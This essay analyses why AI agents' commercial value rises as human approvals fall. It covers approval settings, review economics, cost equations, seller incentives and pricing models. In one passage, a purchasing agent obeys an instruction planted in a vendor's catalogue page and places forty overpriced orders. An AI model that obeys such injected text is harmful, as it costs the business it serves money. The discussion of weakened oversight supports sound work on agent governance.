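# Why the commercial value of AI agents rises as human oversight of them falls

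## How agent products work, who approves their actions and who gets paid

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, editing a file or issuing a refund, whereas a chatbot only answers. Companies released many more agents in 2025 than before, and these agents had more freedom to act, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society.

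Many agent products can ask a person for permission before they act. Each request takes up the buyer's time and limits how much the agent gets done. An agent that asks less often may therefore be worth more, and its seller may be able to charge more. Often the seller, or the company that trained the agent's model, also judges whether the agent is reliable enough to act without permission. That company then has a financial interest in judging the agent reliable.

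### One bug, thirteen actions

Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice on discounted orders, and a programmer there describes the fault to Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the agent's work as a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Each action is a tool call, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The model proposes the call, and the surrounding software, called the harness, runs it, blocks it, or shows the user an approval prompt asking for permission to run it.

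Claude Code's Manual setting prompts the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. Under that setting, an agent fixing the tax bug might first search the shop's code and read three files without a prompt. It then runs the shop's automated tests to reproduce the fault, which brings the first prompt. It corrects the tax calculation, writes a new test for discounted orders and reruns the tests, which brings three more. One test fails, so the agent edits the calculation again and reruns the tests, for two more prompts. Finally, it records the change, uploads it and opens a pull request, a request for colleagues to merge the change into the shared code. These steps bring the last three prompts, so fixing this small bug takes thirteen actions and nine prompts.

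Other settings require fewer approvals. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode drops the prompts for file changes inside the project. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a walled-off area of the computer. Under the usual default described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex edits files and runs commands freely within the project folder but needs approval to write elsewhere or use the network. The folder that holds the project's change history is read-only in that sandbox, so recording a change there should also need approval.

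| Action in the bug fix | Claude Code, Manual | Claude Code, accept edits | Codex, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read code (4 actions) | 0 prompts | 0 | 0 |
| Edit files in the project (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the tests (3) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Record, upload, open pull request (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total prompts | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Autonomy | 31% | 54% | 77% |

Autonomy in the last row means the share of its actions that an agent takes without a person's prior approval. The bug is invented, and the percentages are four, seven and ten out of thirteen actions. The measure is crude because it counts reading a file and uploading code to a shared server as one action each, but anyone with the agent's logs can compute it.

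A refund agent runs the same loop with different risks. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, refunds the money and writes to the customer. Only the last two actions change anything outside the shop's own records, and both are hard to undo. An obvious design asks a person to approve only the payment, or only payments above some amount. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that software is an easier case because people can test and compare the output before they release it.

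### Approving, watching and reviewing

A prompt is one of three ways a person can oversee an agent. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human checkpoint as a point where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input. A person can approve every action beforehand, or approve a written plan and let the agent carry it out. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds another form of approval, in which the agent runs until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then stops for a person.

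A person can also watch the agent work and interrupt it. The agent does not wait for approval and continues until someone stops or redirects it.

The remaining way is to review the finished work. In the shop, a colleague reads the pull request before the change goes live. *READY or Not* (2026) shows how to calculate reliability for businesses that process many similar cases. The agent completes each case, and a rule then either accepts the result or sends it to a person. The reliability of the whole process is the share of all cases that the agent got right and the rule accepted, plus the share sent to people multiplied by the rate at which people resolve them.

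In a hypothetical example, two refund agents each get 84 of 100 cases right on their own, and each passes 20 cases to staff, who settle 19 correctly. The first agent signals its uncertainty reliably, so 76 of the 80 cases it keeps are right, for a total of 95. The second agent's signal is worthless, so about 67 of its 80 are right, for a total of 86. A buyer could sensibly leave the first agent unsupervised far more than the second, although the two have the same success rate on their own. Deciding how much an agent may do unsupervised therefore requires knowing how well anyone can spot its bad cases, as well as how often it succeeds.

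People can stop approving each action and still watch or review an agent's work. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and this passed 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work before it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. That seems fair, though the company was studying its own product, and it acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

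But the sales pitch for agents is that they need less supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) says that under the old default, which required approval for every file change and command, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". A user who walks away no longer approves each action or watches the agent work. In an unattended run, a stretch of agent work that nobody watches while it happens, the only oversight left is review of the finished work, which comes too late to prevent a mistaken refund or email.

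An approval prompt does not guarantee that anyone is overseeing the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, from operator at the lowest level of autonomy through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest. It raises "meaningless approvals" as a design problem at the approver level. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that if people approve as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its settings indicate. It recommends checking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends inserting wrong proposals, blocked before they can do harm, to see whether reviewers notice. A buyer who drops prompts that nobody was reading saves time and loses very little protection, while a buyer who was reviewing them carefully loses much more.

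### Who holds the switch

The developer is the company that trains the underlying model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The application seller sells a finished agent, often built on another company's model, such as a firm that supplies shops with customer-service agents. The buyer is the business or person who pays for the agent and uses it. For Claude Code and Codex, the developer is also the application seller.

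The developer, the buyer and individual users inside the buyer's business can all change the approval setting. *Externalization in LLM Agents* treats autonomy as a setting in the harness that can be adjusted for each task, tool and organisation's policy. The developer chooses the default. Most interactive Claude Code sessions, for example, now begin in auto mode, in which an automated check, instead of the user, decides whether each tool call may run. The buyer's administrator can turn auto mode off for everyone, and Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes how a company can distribute one set of permission rules to all its programmers. The user can change modes with a keystroke during a session. Codex users can set approvals to "never" or hand them to a reviewer agent, and administrators can restrict who or what reviews them.

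These powers are unequal in practice. An administrator has to know that a setting exists before changing it, while a default applies to everyone who does nothing. The developer also has more influence over its own products than over those other companies build on its model. Anthropic reports that it has limited visibility into how its customers build agents on its model, and that it cannot reliably link their separate requests into sessions. The application seller sets the prompts in those agents, and the developer influences them through the model's behaviour, its documentation and its reputation.

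### Three meanings of commercial value

People who call an autonomous agent "more valuable" may be referring to the buyer's gain, the seller's revenue or the seller's profit. The buyer's gain is the value of the work done minus the price, the cost of staff time spent on supervision and the cost of the agent's mistakes. The seller's revenue is what buyers pay. The seller's profit is that revenue minus the cost of providing the service, especially computation.

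Removing an approval prompt cuts supervision time but may raise the cost of mistakes, so the buyer's gain grows only if the time saved is worth more than the extra mistakes cost. For the tax bug, nine prompts at a minute each take nine minutes of a programmer's attention, plus any disruption to their other work. One bad upload that takes the shop offline for an afternoon would cancel the savings on a great many such bugs.

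A seller's revenue and profit are only loosely tied to what the buyer gains. Under a flat monthly fee, a buyer who starts letting agents run for hours gets more work for the same money, while the seller's revenue stays the same, its computing bill rises and its profit falls. Under usage-based pricing, where the buyer pays for computation, longer runs bring in more revenue. The buyer may also pay for the automated checks that replace its own judgement. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans and on accounts billed through its programming interface, these checks count towards token usage when Claude Code makes them as separate requests (a token is the unit of text in which companies measure and usually bill model use). OpenAI likewise warns that automatic review can add to Codex usage. Where a seller charges for each customer problem that its agent resolves with no human taking over, it can earn a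 fee even when the agent wrongly grants a refund and the buyer loses money.

### The argument in four steps

The claim that a developer's income depends on its own trust in its agents needs four steps, and a weak one anywhere breaks it.

1. Fewer approvals make an agent worth more to its buyer.
2. The price captures part of that gain.
3. The developer's trust verdict, its judgement that an agent is reliable enough for some approvals to go, decides or strongly sways how many approvals buyers drop.
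4. The developer therefore earns from a favourable verdict, and the income may bend the verdict.

Step 1 is less obvious than it sounds. Anthropic warns that an agent loses most of its usefulness if it keeps pausing to ask, and the nine prompts of the tax bug support that. But the Singapore Consensus lists concerns about reliability and security among the leading bottlenecks to adoption, and a business with those concerns may buy an agent only if it has approval prompts. Economic theory gives the conditions under which review is worth its cost. Surveys show what buyers want from agents, usage records show what they do with the settings, and controlled tests can measure the time saved and the mistakes let through.

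Price lists and contracts are the main evidence of whether the seller shares in the gain (step 2). Buyers could keep the whole benefit because of competition or a flat fee. Advertising and investor filings are weaker evidence, since they record what a company wants customers or shareholders to believe, but they still help show whether sellers see autonomy as what they are selling. Where the developer only supplies the model, the application seller collects the buyer's money and passes part of it on to the developer as payment for tokens.

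The third step is probably the most contestable. The Singapore Consensus proposes that agent developers use performance data to determine when approval requirements can relax, and that the businesses deploying agents choose their mix of oversight according to the risk and reversibility of each action. The products work roughly this way, so the developer's decision has a real effect. But Anthropic found that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". Automatic approval rose from 20% to over 40% of sessions while Claude Code still asked users to approve each action by default, so users were choosing to drop approvals themselves. A defender of step 3 can answer that the developer had built the automatic mode and chosen to offer it. Usage records from before and after a change of default would help to settle the question, as would the history of developers'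 past decisions.

Step 4 combines a claim about what the developer earns with a claim about how it behaves. If the first three steps hold, the developer does earn more from a favourable verdict, but whether the money changes what it concludes is a separate question. Anthropic's autonomy study, for example, reports a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and advises governments against requiring human approval of every action. Both conclusions suit a company that sells agents, but they may still be correct. The study also acknowledges its limits, including its reliance on one company's data and on Claude's own classifications.

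Developers also have a commercial reason to get the verdict right, because an agent that deletes a customer's data can drive away that customer and several others. This incentive is strongest when failures appear quickly and are easy to trace to the agent, and weak when they are rare, slow to appear or harm someone other than the buyer. Controlled tests can show how accurate a verdict was, while a developer's past decisions can show how it behaved when accuracy and income conflicted, including whether it relaxed approvals before it had the test results and whether it ever restored them even though doing so reduced sales.

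## What economic theory predicts about review and autonomy

### How many tasks one person can supervise

Suppose an agent makes 120 tool calls to finish a task, and a person spends 15 seconds approving each one. The approvals take 30 minutes, so one person can supervise two tasks an hour. If the person reviews only one call in ten, the approvals take three minutes and the limit rises to twenty tasks an hour. This tenfold gain comes entirely from the reduced review, since the agent is no faster or more accurate.

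In practice nobody would reach twenty, because twenty tasks would bring 240 approvals an hour, one every 15 seconds, and leave no time for anything else, including checking the finished work. If checking takes five minutes a task, a person can handle about 1.7 tasks an hour when approving every call, 7.5 when approving one call in ten, and 12 when approving none. Dropping approvals then multiplies the person's output by seven at most, because checking becomes the new limit.

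Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, gathers evidence that software companies have already reached this second limit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whom Bhati cites, studied more than 100,000 developers and estimated that coding tools up to and including autonomous agents raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Review is one explanation for the difference, though companies may also have had little reason to release more software.

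In management theory, "span of control" is the number of subordinates one manager can oversee. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the idea to agents, citing a 1979 result by Keren and Levhari that the best span depends on how much an organisation values low cost compared with reliability. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight as a decision about where to direct scarce attention, weighing the delay from each interruption against the risk of an irreversible error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that approving every step in a long chain of actions is impossible.

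Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a model of the whole economy around this limit in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much more slowly. They argue that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread because people can check them in seconds. They also predict that as agents take on longer tasks, companies will increasingly find it profitable to deploy them without verifying their work.

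If human attention is the scarce input, an agent that uses less of it is worth more to its buyer. But unchecked mistakes cost money, so the buyer has to weigh the attention saved against the cost of those mistakes.

### Weighing a review against a mistake

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, put the buyer's choice into one equation. Let a be the agent's autonomy, c the cost of reviewing one action and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The average cost per action is

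T(a) = (1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

The term (1 − a)c is the cost of the remaining reviews. The rest is the harm from unreviewed actions, which grows faster than autonomy because an error in one unreviewed action can spread to others, and β (beta) measures how far it spreads.

A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and takes 15 seconds per approval costs 25 cents per review. That equals the expected harm from an unreviewed action with, for example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $250 of damage.

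The book illustrates how errors spread with the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees at a time. A vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order were at the limit, the company would overpay by about 333,000 rupees. The book suggests that a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order.

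To find the cheapest level of autonomy, compare what the buyer saves and loses by dropping one more review. The saving is c. The loss is h(1 + 2βa), which consists of the action's own harm, h(1 + βa), and a further βah because the action makes the other unreviewed ones slightly more harmful. Total cost is lowest where the saving equals the loss:

a = (c − h) / (2βh)

If h is at least c, the buyer should review everything. If errors do not spread (β = 0), the buyer should drop every review as soon as h is below c.

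When errors spread, dropping the last review is worthwhile only if the cost of a review, c, is at least (1 + 2β) times the harm it prevents, h. At β = 1.5, the value Darapaneni and colleagues use, c must be at least four times h. They conclude that some autonomy pays when harm is below review cost "but full autonomy does not". That conclusion is too general, because under their equation full autonomy is the cheapest choice whenever h is a quarter of c or less.

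One of the paper's worked figures also needs correcting. The paper reports that the cheapest level of autonomy is 0.78 for a low-stakes agent whose harm per action is "a third" of the review cost, and 0.08 for an agent whose harm is 0.8 of it. The equation gives 0.08 for the riskier agent, but it gives 0.78 for the low-stakes agent only if the ratio is 0.3. With a ratio of exactly one third, the cheapest level is 0.67, and the buyer should review a third of the actions instead of about a fifth.

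The table shows the cost per action at several harm ratios, with β = 1.5 and the cost of reviewing everything set to 1.

| Harm per action ÷ review cost | Cheapest autonomy | Cost at that point | Cost at full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

At a ratio of 0.3, full autonomy costs only 3% more than the best mix, so a buyer could reasonably drop every approval rather than work out which fifth to keep. At 0.5, full autonomy costs 25% more than reviewing everything, and even the best mix saves only 8%.

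Full autonomy is rarely the cheapest option for a whole job because most jobs mix safe and risky actions. In the sales-tax bug, the agent should search the shop's code freely because the expected harm is near zero, but uploading the change could take the shop offline. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend setting a separate level of autonomy for each class of action, with autonomy for some classes fixed at zero by law. Having the agent ask only before the upload may be close to the best mix, even though its overall autonomy looks high.

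The equation also leaves out the value of the work an agent could do while it waits for approval. A buyer with plenty of work for the agent should add that value to c. If this doubles c from 1 to 2 while h stays at 0.5, the cost-minimizing level of autonomy rises from 0.33 to 1. Better agents also justify more autonomy, because they make fewer mistakes and their waiting time is worth more. On this theory, buyers should want fewer approvals as agents improve, even without persuasion from sellers.

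### Reviewers who tire or lose their skills

The analysis so far assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. Suppose instead that they catch only a share of them, and that the mistakes they miss spread like any others. When c = 1 and h = 0.5, the level of autonomy that minimizes cost rises only from 0.33 to about 0.38 if reviewers catch 80% of mistakes. If they catch only half, reviewing everything costs 1.44 per action and full autonomy costs 1.25, so the buyer does best with no approvals.

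How many mistakes reviewers catch may depend on how often the agent asks. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for a fixed number of reviews (the capacity), then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. The reviewer judged 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 50, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 22% when the reviewer saw 72% of them. With a capacity of 25, 57% got through under full review, and 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of the actions.

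If real reviewers behave this way, some autonomy makes an agent safer as well as cheaper. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the simulation involved no human reviewers. It shows that asking for review less often can be safer, but the 64% and 72% figures should not be used to choose settings for real agents.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a slower effect in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. People who hand work to an automated system get less practice at it and become worse at noticing when the system is wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this kind of decline can go on for a long time before any visible failure. In the cost model, a buyer who drops approvals this year may find next year that the remaining reviews catch too little to be worth paying for, and drop those too.

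Mitchell and colleagues recommend improving review rather than giving it up. They want developers to build deliberate pauses and clearer displays into agents, and businesses that use agents to rotate reviewers and maintain reviewers' skills. These measures would raise the share of mistakes that reviewers catch.

### Setting review cost and reliability together

Darapaneni and colleagues treat the cost of a review and the harm from a mistake as given. In practice, a buyer chooses a rule for which actions a person reviews, and that rule determines both the total cost of review and the number of mistakes that get through.

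In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) tested a rule for when to send a step to a person, using a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases and about 1.6 million steps. The rule sends a step to a person if the records hold fewer than 50 examples of the situation, if the purchase has a high value, or if the next step is too hard to predict. They measured unpredictability in bits, where two bits is equivalent to four equally likely next steps.

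With a limit of two bits, the agent could take 72.2% of steps alone but complete only 49.6% of purchases alone. With a stricter limit of 1.5 bits, it could take 53.3% of steps alone but complete only 7.1% of purchases alone.

This gap matters commercially because a buyer can leave an agent unattended only if it never stops to ask for approval. If each call in the 120-call task independently had a one-in-ten chance of needing approval, only about one task in 300,000 would run without interruption. For half of the tasks to do so, the agent could ask about no more than one call in roughly 170. The cost equation puts the same value on each approval, so it understates what removing the last few is worth to a buyer who wants to leave the agent unattended.

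Pal and Bhattacharya also simulated an agent that learned from the earliest 80% of purchases and handled the rest. The strictest of three settings required 3.02 human interventions per purchase, and 55.6% of purchases finished with every unsupervised step correct. Looser settings cut interventions to 2.26 and then 1.90, while correct completions fell to 49.6% and then 45.2%.

These results imply that cutting interventions from 3.02 to 2.26 pays only if a failed purchase costs less than about 13 interventions, and that cutting them further to 1.90 pays only if it costs less than about 8. Each further cut in supervision is harder to justify, as in the cost equation, but here the pattern comes from company records. However, the simulated agent simply chose the most common next step every time, and any departure from what the company had actually done counted as an error, though some departures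 were probably harmless.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, fixes a quality target and looks for the least review that meets it. Suppose the agent gets a share σ of its outputs right, reviewers catch a share k of its errors, and the buyer wants a share p of the final work to be right. People must then review at least this share of the outputs:

(p − σ) / ((1 − σ)k)

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of its errors and the target accuracy is 80%, so people must review 85% of the outputs. By the same formula, they must review 31% if the agent is right 75% of the time, and none if it is right 80% of the time. Raising the estimate of the agent's accuracy from 55% to 75% therefore cuts the required review by nearly two-thirds, and a trust verdict is largely an estimate of this kind. If the target were 90% and the agent were right 55% of the time,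 even reviewing every output would not reach the target, and Azevedo advises against delegating the task in such cases.

The estimate can easily be wrong. Suppose an agent is right 67% of the time and reviewers catch and correct 70% of its errors. The delivered work is then right 90% of the time. A buyer who judges the agent by the delivered work may conclude that it no longer needs review, drop the reviewers, and get work that is right only 67% of the time. Azevedo calls this masking and recommends judging the agent on its output before anyone corrects it. A developer that relies on customers' satisfaction with reviewed work could make the same mistake.

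Estimates also go out of date as the agent's work changes. Azevedo calculates how long an agent can run unsupervised by dividing its margin above the quality target by the rate at which quality slips. If the margin were six percentage points and quality slipped by one point a month, the agent could run unsupervised for six months. Azevedo tested the theory on artificial data and a partly reconstructed workflow, so its formulas are more useful for seeing how the quantities depend on each other than for forecasting.

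Bhati's "autonomy budget" adds computing costs. Each task uses three limited resources: money for computation, tolerance for risk and human attention. The best plan yields the most value from finished, checked work after subtracting the amount of each resource used, multiplied by a weight the organisation sets. Bhati proposes this as a way of thinking and has not tested it, but it explains why two buyers may value the same agent very differently. A bank that cannot tolerate an unauthorised payment gains little from an agent that asks for approval less often, however overworked its staff are, whereas a small company short of programmers may gain a great deal.

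### Adding the seller

In each of these models, the party that chooses the level of autonomy also bears its costs. Darapaneni and colleagues note that an AI agent has no interests of its own, unlike the managers and employees economists usually study, so incentive pay cannot align it. Their equation omits the company selling the agent, which does have interests.

The extension below is an illustration and comes from no published paper. Suppose the seller captures a share θ (theta) of the review cost that buyers save, through its prices, and bears a share s of the harm. Its gain per action is

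θca − sha(1 + βa)

and it earns most when autonomy is

a = ((θ/s)c − h) / (2βh)

This is the earlier formula with c multiplied by θ/s. If the best level of autonomy lies between none and full, the seller wants more autonomy than the level that minimises total cost exactly when θ is greater than s, meaning that its share of the savings is larger than its share of the damage. If the shares are equal, the seller wants the level that minimises total cost.

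If c = 1, h = 0.5, β = 1.5, θ = 0.3 and s = 0.2, total cost is lowest at an autonomy level of 0.33, but the seller prefers 0.67. The table shows the gain or loss in dollars per 10,000 actions, compared with reviewing every action. These figures are for a review cost of $1 and a buyer who bears all the harm that the seller does not.

| Autonomy | Seller | Buyer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 406 | 375 | 781 |
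| 0.33 | 500 | 333 | 833 |
| 0.50 | 625 | 0 | 625 |
| 0.67 | 667 | −667 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 500 | −3,000 | −2,500 |

At the seller's preferred autonomy level of 0.67, the total cost is the same as when everything is reviewed, so the seller's $667 gain is entirely the buyer's loss. The seller does not want full autonomy, because its own share of the harm would then reduce its gain. Choosing 0.67 over 0.33 earns the seller only $167 more but costs the buyer $1,000.

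A seller with these incentives has little reason to make reviewing easier. If better tools cut the cost of a review from 1 to 0.6, the lowest-cost level of autonomy in this example drops from 0.33 to 0.07, eliminating most of the savings the seller could charge for. The seller could charge for the tools instead, but they would make approvals more attractive.

A developer that only supplies the model has its own θ and s. The developer's share of the harm may well be smaller, because angry customers deal with the application seller instead.

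### Why buyers might refuse, and why they might not

The obvious reply is that buyers would not accept a loss. In the example, the buyer does best at an autonomy of 0.25 and loses money at anything above 0.50. A buyer who knows this and controls the approval setting will choose 0.25, whatever the seller prefers. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) supports this reply with a model in which the risk of security breaches may lead companies to use less AI.

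But the buyer has to know h. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and the buyer believes it is 0.3, perhaps because the developer has announced that its agents are reliable enough to act alone. The buyer then freely chooses an autonomy of 0.64, almost exactly what the seller wants. It expects to gain about $1,470 per 10,000 actions but actually loses about $530. This is how step 3 would work in the model, with the trust verdict affecting the buyer's choice through the buyer's estimate of harm.

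Refusal also works less well when others bear some of the harm. If outsiders, such as the buyer's own customers, bear 30% of it, the buyer's share falls from 80% to 50% and its preferred autonomy rises from 0.25 to 0.60. Buyer and seller then want nearly the same level of autonomy, and both profit at 0.67 while outsiders are harmed. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* reaches a similar result for breaches that spread beyond the company. The company may use more AI than is best for society, even though it uses less than it would without the risk. Catalini and colleagues make the same criticism of unverified agents, whose users keep the gains and spread the risk to others.

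Reputation is a better reason for optimism, because a seller that loses customers after a failure bears a larger share of the harm than its contract assigns to it. Legal liability also raises this share, s, and Catalini and colleagues expect sellers to compete by insuring their agents' results, which would raise it further. Competition can also lower θ by passing more of the savings to buyers.

This depends heavily on how much of the harm customers trace to the agent. Suppose each dollar of traced harm costs the seller 40 cents in lost future profit, on top of the 20% of all harm it already bears. If customers trace half of the harm, s rises to 0.4 and the seller prefers an autonomy of 0.17, which is below the cheapest level. If they trace a tenth, s rises only to 0.24 and the seller prefers 0.50.

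It is often difficult to trace a loss to its cause. In the purchasing example, Darapaneni and colleagues list several joint causes of the bad orders: the vendor's page, the system that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the permission to place orders, and the monthly review that let them continue. A company that discovered the overpayment might blame its own purchasing rules, the vendor, or the agent.

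The case with s at 0.4 also shows that a seller can be too cautious. A developer whose failures are widely reported, while the time it saves customers goes unnoticed, might keep approval prompts that most buyers would be better off without. Whether a particular developer allows too much autonomy or too little depends on the sizes of θ and s, which theory alone does not determine.

### The missing numbers

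Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the parameters of their equation. They suggest that readers log an agent's actions for a week, mark each as reviewed or unreviewed and as correct or harmful, and calculate the harm ratio and β from the log.

That would work for frequent, small mistakes. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $250 of damage per action has an h of 25 cents, and a log of 10,000 actions would contain about ten such mistakes. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $250,000 of damage per action also has an h of 25 cents, but there is a 99% chance that a log of the same length would contain no mistakes. A buyer who saw that clean log would conclude that the agent is safe to leave alone.

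Developers can estimate h better than buyers can, at least for products they run themselves, because they can pool records from thousands of buyers. Buyers therefore have a good reason to rely on a developer's estimate, even though the developer may profit from a low one. Independent tests could supply some of the evidence buyers lack, particularly for mistakes that are easy to provoke.

Prices give some evidence about θ, although sellers rarely state what share of a customer's savings they are trying to capture. Contracts and liability law determine part of s. The rest depends on how many customers would leave after a serious failure. A developer that has never had such a failure can only guess at that number when it decides which approvals to drop.

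## What price lists and contracts show

Removing a human approval step earns the seller more only if that step affects something the buyer pays for. Buyers may pay for an agent per employee, per token, per task, per result or by flat subscription, and removing the same step can raise the seller's income under one pricing model and lower it under another.

Suppose the online shop's customer-service agent handles 10,000 conversations a month and settles half of them without a person taking over. Twenty employees handle the other 5,000. The shop then lets the agent pay small refunds without an employee's approval, and the share it settles alone rises to 65%. Fourteen employees can handle the remaining 3,500 conversations.

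Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, prices its Agentforce agents in several ways at once. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* lists a $125 monthly licence per employee, $2 per conversation, 10 cents per action, and $2 per conversation the agent resolves. The table applies those prices to the shop. The per-action row is based on six actions per conversation, plus two more for each refund the agent now completes.

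| What the shop pays for | Before | After | Change in seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for service staff ($125) | $2,500 | $1,750 | −30% |
| Conversations ($2) | $20,000 | $20,000 | 0% |
| Actions ($0.10) | $6,000 | $6,300 | +5% |
| Resolutions ($2) | $10,000 | $13,000 | +30% |

In all four cases the seller's computing bill goes up slightly, because the agent now carries out refund steps that an employee used to do.

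### Seats and conversations

A seller that charges per employee loses revenue when its agent works well, because the customer needs fewer licences. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, uses this as a selling point in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, which advises buyers to ask older vendors how much the buyer's licence bill will shrink.

The argument is weaker against a vendor that charges for both seats and resolutions, as Zendesk does. Aissist, a software vendor that reviewed Zendesk's prices in August 2026, listed one plan at $115 per employee per month and found no published price for a resolution. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* estimates that price at about $1.50 for customers who commit to a volume in advance. Losing six of the shop's seats would therefore cost Zendesk $690 a month, while 1,500 more resolutions would bring in $2,250. Each of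 the shop's employees handles 250 conversations a month, so a seat earns Zendesk 46 cents per conversation, and Zendesk gains revenue whenever it charges more than that for a resolution.

When a seller charges per conversation, removing approvals doesn't change its revenue, though a more capable agent might persuade the shop to send it more conversations. HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, charged $1 for each conversation its agent handled until April 2026, according to The Pricing Conundrum. It then switched to $0.50 for each conversation the agent resolves, so its income now depends on how much the agent finishes alone. The shop's monthly bill would have been $10,000 under the old price, with or without the refund approvals. Under the new price, it is $2,500 with them and $3,250 without.

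### Tokens, and buyers who watch the bill

When a developer charges by the token, removing an approval adds little to the bill for each task but lets the buyer run more tasks. One person could run the 120-call task about 1.7 times an hour with approvals and 12 times without them. If each task used $3 of tokens, the developer's revenue from that person would rise from about $5 to $36 an hour. Its computing costs would rise in the same proportion, and so would its profit, provided that it sells tokens for more than they cost to produce.

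Under token pricing, the buyer pays the developer whether or not the work is good, and pays again when a failed task has to be rerun. The buyer therefore bears all the risk of a poor result, as well as the risk of an unpredictable bill.

Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. An AI consultant also told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars in one month on Claude, Anthropic's model. That story is third-hand and the client is unnamed, so it is better evidence of the mood among buyers than of typical spending. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called corporate concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

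Removing approvals does not raise an AI developer's revenue if the buyer has a fixed budget and already spends all of it. If a company allows its programmers $50,000 of tokens a month and they use the full amount, dropping approvals only means they spend it sooner. A buyer can also move to a cheaper model, which one executive quoted by Axios called an "existential" risk for the AI companies.

Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* attributes the spread of outcome prices to buyers' worries about token costs. If that is right, their dislike of usage bills is pushing sellers towards the pricing that most directly rewards autonomy.

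### Flat subscriptions and the free check

Under a flat subscription, unattended runs can make a profitable customer unprofitable. Suppose a coding subscription costs $100 a month and an hour of agent work costs the seller $2 in computation. A programmer who approves each action keeps the agent busy for 20 hours a month, which leaves the seller $60. If the programmer starts leaving the agent running overnight and uses 60 hours a month, the seller loses $20.

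Sellers protect themselves with usage limits. With a 40-hour limit, the seller in this example keeps at least $20 of the $100. A limit also gives heavy users a reason to move to a more expensive plan. If that plan costs $200 and its subscribers use 60 hours each, the seller keeps $80 from each. If the seller used to keep $60 from every subscriber, and each one now either reaches the limit or upgrades, two-thirds must upgrade for the seller to keep as much as before. So a developer with many subscribers who rarely reach the limit has a financial reason to keep approvals, or at least no reason to remove them quickly.

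Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic also stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users for the tokens that the automated check uses. Auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers and those who pay through the API, but Anthropic said it planned to make it the default and drop the charge for them over the following month.

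The charge was small, since Anthropic describes the check as using few extra tokens per action. If a check cost one cent and a human approval took 25 cents' worth of an employee's time, the check already saved the buyer 24 cents, and waiving the charge raises the saving to 25. The waiver matters more for how users see the choice. An approval prompt adds nothing to the bill, but the check used up tokens on every action, so a programmer watching a usage limit had a reason to keep approving actions by hand.

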